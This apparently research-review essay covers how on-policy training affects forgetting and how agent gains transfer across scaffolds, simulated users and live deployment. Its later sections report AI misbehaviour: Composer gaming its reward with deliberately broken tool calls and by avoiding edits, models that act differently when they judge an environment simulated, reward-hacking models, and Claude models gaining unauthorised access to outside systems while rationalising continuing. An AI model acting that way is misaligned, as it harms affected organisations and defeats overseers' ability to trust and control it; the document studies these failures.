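Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, come closer to isolating the effect of the states' source. Their teacher is a copy of the student that sees a demonstration in its prompt. On the tool-call task, they used the same teacher to compare distillation on the teacher's answers with distillation on the student's own, and the student did better with its own. The comparison doesn't control for computation, since their on-policy method used about 2.5 times as much as SFT.

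The benefit also depended on how good the teacher was. On chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion. The smaller model was probably worse at using the demonstration in its prompt, which made it a weaker teacher. A full crossed experiment would measure this kind of interaction.

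Joshi and colleagues compared self-distillation with SFT after choosing settings for both learning and retention. The two methods performed similarly on chemistry and tool calls. On bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on other tasks, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. When the loss on other tasks was capped at 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and SFT only 7.3. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates. On-policy states may therefore make it easier to avoid forgetting without being necessary for it.

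### Students of degraded teachers

If the source of the states matters most, a student that writes its own text might avoid its teacher's faults. Nie tested this in May 2026 with Qwen3-0.6B-Base and school math problems from GSM8K. Nie first used a deliberately harsh round of SFT to make a teacher that was worse than the base model on every test. The student then wrote partial solutions, the teacher briefly continued them, and the student learned from the continuations.

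| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
| Harsh SFT (the teacher) | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 |
| Student of that teacher | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.430 |
| Mild SFT | 0.512 | 0.295 | 0.444 |
| RL | 0.472 | 0.290 | 0.442 |

The student beat its teacher on all three tests, but the base model did too, so a student that had learned almost nothing would also have beaten the teacher. The student's gain over the base model on GSM8K was only 1.8 points, or nine questions if the test had 500, as seems likely from the scores. Mild SFT scored highest and caused almost no forgetting.

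In another version, the student still wrote the text, but the teacher supplied next-token probabilities instead of continuations. The score fell to 0.040, so the largest effect in this experiment came from changing the feedback. Other groups have trained students successfully with next-token probabilities, so the drop may be specific to Nie's set-up.

*SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, a 2026 blog post by nrehiew, describes a similar experiment. The model had to repair a faulty function without rewriting anything else. One teacher learned the task by SFT and another by RL, and each then taught a student by on-policy distillation. LiveCodeBench measures general programming ability.

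| Model | Repairs that worked | Distance from the original code (lower is better) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT teacher | 0.775 | 0.450 | 0.286 |
| RL teacher | 0.792 | 0.063 | 0.320 |
| Student of the SFT teacher | 0.800 | 0.059 | 0.297 |
| Student of the RL teacher | 0.787 | 0.055 | 0.314 |

The SFT teacher often rewrote far too much code, but its student did not. The choice of teacher made almost no difference to the students' performance on the repair task, though it may have mattered more for retention. nrehiew describes both students' forgetting as slight, but the SFT teacher's student recovered only about a third of the difference between the two teachers on LiveCodeBench. The experiment didn't include a student trained on the teachers' own text, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the student's states.

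### Does drift predict forgetting?

Nie's results seem to conflict with *RL's Razor*. The harsh SFT teacher and its student drifted almost equally far from the base model (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the teacher kept about 83% of the base model's scores on the two retention tests, while the student kept about 95%.

However, Nie sampled text from each model and compared simple features of the words, while *RL's Razor* compares the probabilities the models give to outputs. A model that starts writing 13 instead of 12 in its sums may have changed its probabilities a great deal while hardly changing its vocabulary. Nie's result shows that drift in wording poorly predicts forgetting, but it doesn't test the claim about KL.

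Chen and colleagues tested that claim more directly, measuring KL in the same direction for their two smallest models. GRPO always had the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But in four of the six combinations of model and task, the SFT version with the higher KL forgot less. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MMLU lost 14.0 points when it learned from its own answers (KL 3.0) and 11.9 points when it learned from the larger model's (KL 9.2). The overall correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. Each KL estimate used only 100 examples, so some of these reversals may be noise.

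Evidence from other groups is also mixed. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT moved a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model furthest from its base version and caused the most forgetting. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues found the opposite relation in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), where RL gave a 3-billion-parameter model a higher KL than SFT but caused less forgetting. However, they measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one, and started RL from the SFT model. KL on the new task is a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it may not be the cause.

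### Changing the targets but not the states

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the demonstrations but left out of the loss any token to which the model gave a low probability while strongly predicting a different one. This almost eliminated forgetting. The model's context still contained the same expert text, so expert states alone can't have caused most of the forgetting in that experiment.

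Zhang and colleagues, who introduced hinted decoding, conclude that changing the loss can't fully prevent forgetting when the training text is far from what the model would write. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma student than in a Qwen student. Only the Gemma student had already been through post-training, so the model family may not be the only reason. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that, with enough data from a suitable source, SFT can generalise as well as RL.

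Training a model on its own states can also harm it. Lauffer and colleagues' larger coding agent got worse after they fine-tuned it on its own successful runs. Those runs came from a fixed version of the agent, so stale data may have contributed.

### What remains to be separated

Training on the student's states usually helps when the teacher stays the same. This was true for tool calls in the self-distillation experiment, and Gao and colleagues found it for agents, mainly in recovery from mistakes. But the feedback can matter just as much as the source of the states. For example, the Qwen team's on-policy distillation outperformed RL, although both methods trained on the student's own text.

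Good evidence shows that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but the evidence that the states are the reason is weak. On-policy data also provides more familiar targets, and gentler updates or ignoring a few tokens can prevent much of the forgetting caused by training on expert text.

None of these experiments compares outcome rewards with a teacher's advice on both sources of states at equal compute. Most of the work on forgetting also leaves out how the environment responds to an agent's mistakes. An agent can't learn those responses from tuning on expert runs, however careful the tuning, so the source of the states may matter more for recovering from mistakes than for forgetting.

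## Do the gains survive a change of tools, users or environment?

A model trained on its own attempts encounters the states its mistakes lead to, but only in the environment its developers built. The error messages came from the training scaffold, another language model may have played the user, and a bad command damaged nothing outside a disposable container. Researchers test how much of the gains carry over to deployment by training a model in one setting and evaluating it in another.

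### A different scaffold

*Orchard* (2026) describes a simple test of this kind with coding agents. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model each learned from 12,000 successful runs by a teacher. One copy's runs came from mini-swe-agent, a light scaffold with few tools, and the other's came from OpenHands, which has more tools and more structured output. The teacher, task source and training recipe were the same. The table gives each copy's score on SWE-bench Verified.

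| Scaffold in training | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model solved 22.0% of the tasks in OpenHands. The copy trained in mini-swe-agent solved 19.0% there, so the training brought no gain in OpenHands. The bugs and repositories were the same in both tests, but the scaffold sets the format of tool calls and their results, so a new scaffold makes the states unfamiliar from the first turn.

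These copies had only imitated a teacher. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports a test that added RL after SFT, with the same base model. The tasks were everyday jobs for a personal assistant. ZeroClaw is a lighter, less complex scaffold than OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex.

| Scaffolds in training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
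| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

After training in ZeroClaw alone, the model gained about a quarter to a third as much in the other two scaffolds as it did in ZeroClaw. We can't attribute this transfer to RL, because the coding test used different tasks and scaffolds. The model in the last row trained in all three scaffolds, so its results show how much it helps to train in the scaffold used for testing, not how well gains transfer. In Codex, that training added nearly 16 points.

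A better test of varied training uses a scaffold that was not in the training data. *Orchard* compares three finished coding models on Kimi-CLI, a command-line scaffold from Moonshot AI that none of them had trained with.

| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Kimi-CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | 64.0% | Malformed tool calls | Malformed tool calls |
| OpenSWE-32B | 62.4% | 54.9% | 3.6% |
| Orchard-SWE | 62.1% | 64.3% | 45.0% |

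The three scores in OpenHands are almost equal, and they don't predict how the models perform in other scaffolds. Orchard-SWE was trained on 107,000 runs in two scaffolds and kept most of its ability in the third. The variety of scaffolds may not be the only reason, because its training also used two teachers and two sources of tasks. Even this model scored 19 points lower in Kimi-CLI than in mini-swe-agent.

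How the training scaffolds differ may matter more than how many there are. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, a model can come to rely on its training scaffold for cues to reflect and to stop, and it then plans badly in a scaffold without them. KAT-Coder's developers therefore vary the format of tool calls during RL. They also mix mini-swe-agent, which leaves the history intact, with products such as Claude Code and Codex, so that the model gets used to cut or compressed histories.

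### Changed rules and the claim that SFT memorises

Many researchers expect RL to transfer better than SFT. The best-known evidence comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to write an equation that made 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It gave its moves as compass directions such as "north" in training and as relative directions such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

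Chu and colleagues also changed the model's visual input. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on New York routes and tested it in other cities. SFT and RL started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used equal computation in the tests with changed rules.

| What changed | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
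| Card values (images) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words (text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words (images) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

SFT lowered every score, while RL raised them all, though by only 3 to 3.5 points with new card values. The rows for direction words give accuracy per step, which makes the results look better than accuracy over whole routes would. At 91.8% per step, a model would finish a ten-step route about 43% of the time if its errors were independent.

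Part of RL's advantage came from repeated attempts. In the card game, a checking program responded to each answer, and the model could then revise it. RL raised the score under the new card values by 0.48 points with one check per problem and by 5.99 points with ten, using the same total computation. The longer runs include the model's own wrong answers and the checker's replies, so this result is consistent with the argument for training on a model's own mistakes.

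*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of SFT's failure to generalize to fixed prompts. If a king counts as 10 in every training example, a model can answer correctly while ignoring the instruction that says so. Varying the instructions during training removed this shortcut, and SFT models then handled new instructions well. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations helped with harder versions of the tasks, such as larger box-pushing puzzles. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL. This is good evidence that better data can improve SFT's generalization. But Chu and colleagues' RL model was also trained under a single rule, so fixed prompts can't explain why RL generalized without these changes.

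In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that some studies may have stopped training too early. When the team fine-tuned models on long worked solutions, performance in other domains first fell, then recovered and improved. Transfer also depended on the quality of the solutions and the ability of the base model. These were reasoning tasks, so longer training might not help an agent that has learned one scaffold's tool format.

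How well RL transfers also depends on the SFT before it. *Orchard* compares RL on Python tasks from two starting points. After SFT on 512 runs, RL raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which is in Python, from 48.1% to 50.1%, and its score on a benchmark in other programming languages from 22.0% to 28.7%. After SFT on the full 107,000 runs, RL raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 64.3% to 67.5%. It slightly lowered the score on the other languages from 51.0%, though this was still much higher than the 28.7% reached with less SFT. *Orchard* suggests that heavy SFT leaves less varied behaviour for RL to build on.

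Chu and colleagues found that RL could not restore performance under new rules after excessive SFT. They also found that RL failed completely without any SFT, because the base model's rambling answers contained nothing the checker could score.

### New kinds of task

In Xi and colleagues' RL experiments, gains averaged only about 3 points outside the training environment. The results also suggest why some skills carry over and others don't. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's score in WebShop, the simulated online shop, after training in one environment.

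| Training environment | WebShop score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.6 |
| WebShop | 86.5 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 47.1 |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 38.3 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 34.3 |
| BabyAI (a grid world) | 10.3 |

The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. After training on search questions, it searched for the important details and picked them out of the results, which also works in a shop. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model trained there had come to depend on this list. That would explain why it did so badly in a shop that doesn't provide one. On-policy training in BabyAI can't correct this habit, because every state the model reaches there includes the list.

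Some environments are also hard to transfer to. ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so an agent that uses the wrong command format gets no information about what to change. Transfer within a single environment was strong. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Agents trained in several environments do well in those environments. When Xi and colleagues trained a WebShop agent further on TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for an agent trained on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score barely changed. But adding a training environment can hurt performance in environments the agent hasn't trained in. An agent trained only on TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, and further training on BabyAI lowered this to 23.0.

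*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that training environments favour transfer when their states contain more information and their tasks require more planning. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports broad transfer after RL in a general-purpose computer sandbox. The trained models used the computer more purposefully in other domains, and some of their reasoning habits carried over to questions they answered without the computer. A computer with files, programs and outside resources may resemble more deployments than a grid world does.

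### Simulated users and real ones

In a conversation, the user is part of the environment. Developers often train against a language model that simulates the user, because training with real people is slow and expensive.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the simulator matters by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with RL and changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a chat model instructed to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that people had sent to chatbots. The researchers then recruited 283 people, who each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns.

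| Simulator in training | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | Wins over the starting assistant, with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training against the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people showed no preference for the trained assistant over the starting one. People preferred the assistant trained on more realistic users in a modest majority of comparisons. That assistant also did as well with the role-playing simulator as the one trained against it. The scores aren't directly comparable with people's preferences because other language models assigned them.

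Making the role-player more realistic helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real requests, opening with real first messages and adding personalities such as impatience raised the trained assistant's win rate over the starting assistant from 55.4% to 61.3%. Assistants trained with the fine-tuned simulator reached 68.4%, or 75.0% with a larger version of it. Larger role-playing models brought no clear gain, and Suh and colleagues suggest this is because a stronger chat model writes more fluently but no more like a real user.

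When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the gap between the assistants also grew during a conversation, as the one trained with a role-player got worse faster with each turn. Suh and colleagues compare this to how errors compound under distribution shift. In mathematics and coding, however, the choice of simulator made no significant difference. Those tasks usually have a correct answer that depends little on how the user behaves.

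If simulated users are unrealistic, a developer who both trains and tests an agent with them may not notice that it is unprepared for real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real users with 31 simulators on a benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to users. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with real users. The simulators' feedback was also always positive, while real users expressed dissatisfaction.

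The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a counterexample, UserRL, which trained models with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning, persuasion and clarifying what a user wants. A mid-sized open model trained this way outperformed proprietary models, and tests with real people confirmed the result. Suh and colleagues' human study covered only writing, where success depends heavily on a person's taste, so role-playing users may be good enough for tasks with clearer goals.

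### From simulation to live use

One way to avoid an unrealistic simulation is to train on the live product. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, does this with its Composer model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. Their process has four steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model to users and records how they respond.
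2. It turns these responses into rewards and updates the weights.
3. It tests the new version for serious regressions.
4. It releases the new version and starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the model that Cursor is updating. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor didn't compare these small gains with the effect of the same amount of extra training in simulation, so we can't tell how much the live data mattered.

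Live training also gives the model new ways to raise its reward without helping users. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose these problems sooner than a benchmark would. That is plausible when a model stops editing code, but less so when users don't notice the harm.

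Even a very accurate simulation may not produce the same behaviour as live use, because the model may detect that it is in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that the model can sometimes detect whether its environment is real and that it behaves differently in RL than in production, though he gave no figures.

### Does safe behaviour carry over?

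Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long reasoning improved models' reasoning in other domains but made the models less safe. A developer who tracked only task scores would have missed the decline in safety.

Many of the states that models meet in safety training come from chat. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, examined models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts made these models behave well in chat-like tests but helped less on agentic tasks. A model's safe reply to a worrying question is therefore weak evidence of how it will act fifty turns into a task with terminal access.

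In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' prompts said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

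In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed other instances of the model single tool outputs from the run, without the preceding history, those instances were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently after a long history that included its own earlier reasoning.

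Anthropic also restarted the run from various points, adding clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

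Anthropic found no single root cause for these incidents and doesn't blame them on training in simulated environments. Some RL runs contained the same biased reasoning, but it didn't become more common during training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment environments to RL reduced this reasoning on a test kept separate from training. The incidents are good evidence that the models' behaviour was unsafe outside the conditions that the tests assumed, but they don't show which part of training was responsible.

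Severe cases seem to have been rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other cases as serious. But most of those runs probably had no connection to outside systems, so the search is weak evidence of how the models would have behaved if connected.

Testing for this problem is hard because the test is usually a simulation too. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to real systems. Its tests before release had missed the problem, and none had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

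### Broad training or data from each deployment

Because developers can't predict every tool or user, some make training as varied as they can. A model trained with many kinds of tools and users may learn what they have in common. Orchard-SWE's score in Kimi-CLI supports this, as does the assistant that trained with realistic users and also did well with role-playing ones. But variety alone isn't enough, since one badly chosen environment can undo gains from another, as happened with BabyAI.

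Others prefer to train in the setting where the model will work. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running RL in the same scaffold that customers use, with the same tools and prompt format, so that changes to the product also change the training. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) also adapts the scaffold. During RL, a separate teacher model looks for recurring problems and proposes changes to the tools, and the developer then deploys the model and scaffold together. This approach beat GRPO with the standard OpenHands scaffold on three benchmarks. A possible drawback, suggested by Orchard-SWE's rivals, is that a model fitted closely to one scaffold may be of little use in another.

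The *OpenForgeRL* experiment is the closest thing to a direct comparison, and it favours variety. Agents trained in all three scaffolds scored 48.5% in ZeroClaw, compared with 46.0% for those trained in ZeroClaw alone. The difference is small and comes from one model, but it suggests that variety needn't reduce performance in the target setting. Laguna's developers combined the two approaches, using supervised data from several scaffolds and making only the RL stage specific to their product.

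The choice also depends on what a developer can know in advance. A company that controls its own product can train in the exact scaffold, and with enough users it can learn from live use. A group that releases a model's weights can't know which scaffold people will choose, so it has more reason to train broadly. Neither can safely collect live examples of rare, harmful actions, because the harm would have to happen first. Developers have to rely on varied simulations for those cases, even though a model may behave differently when it treats a situation as simulated.
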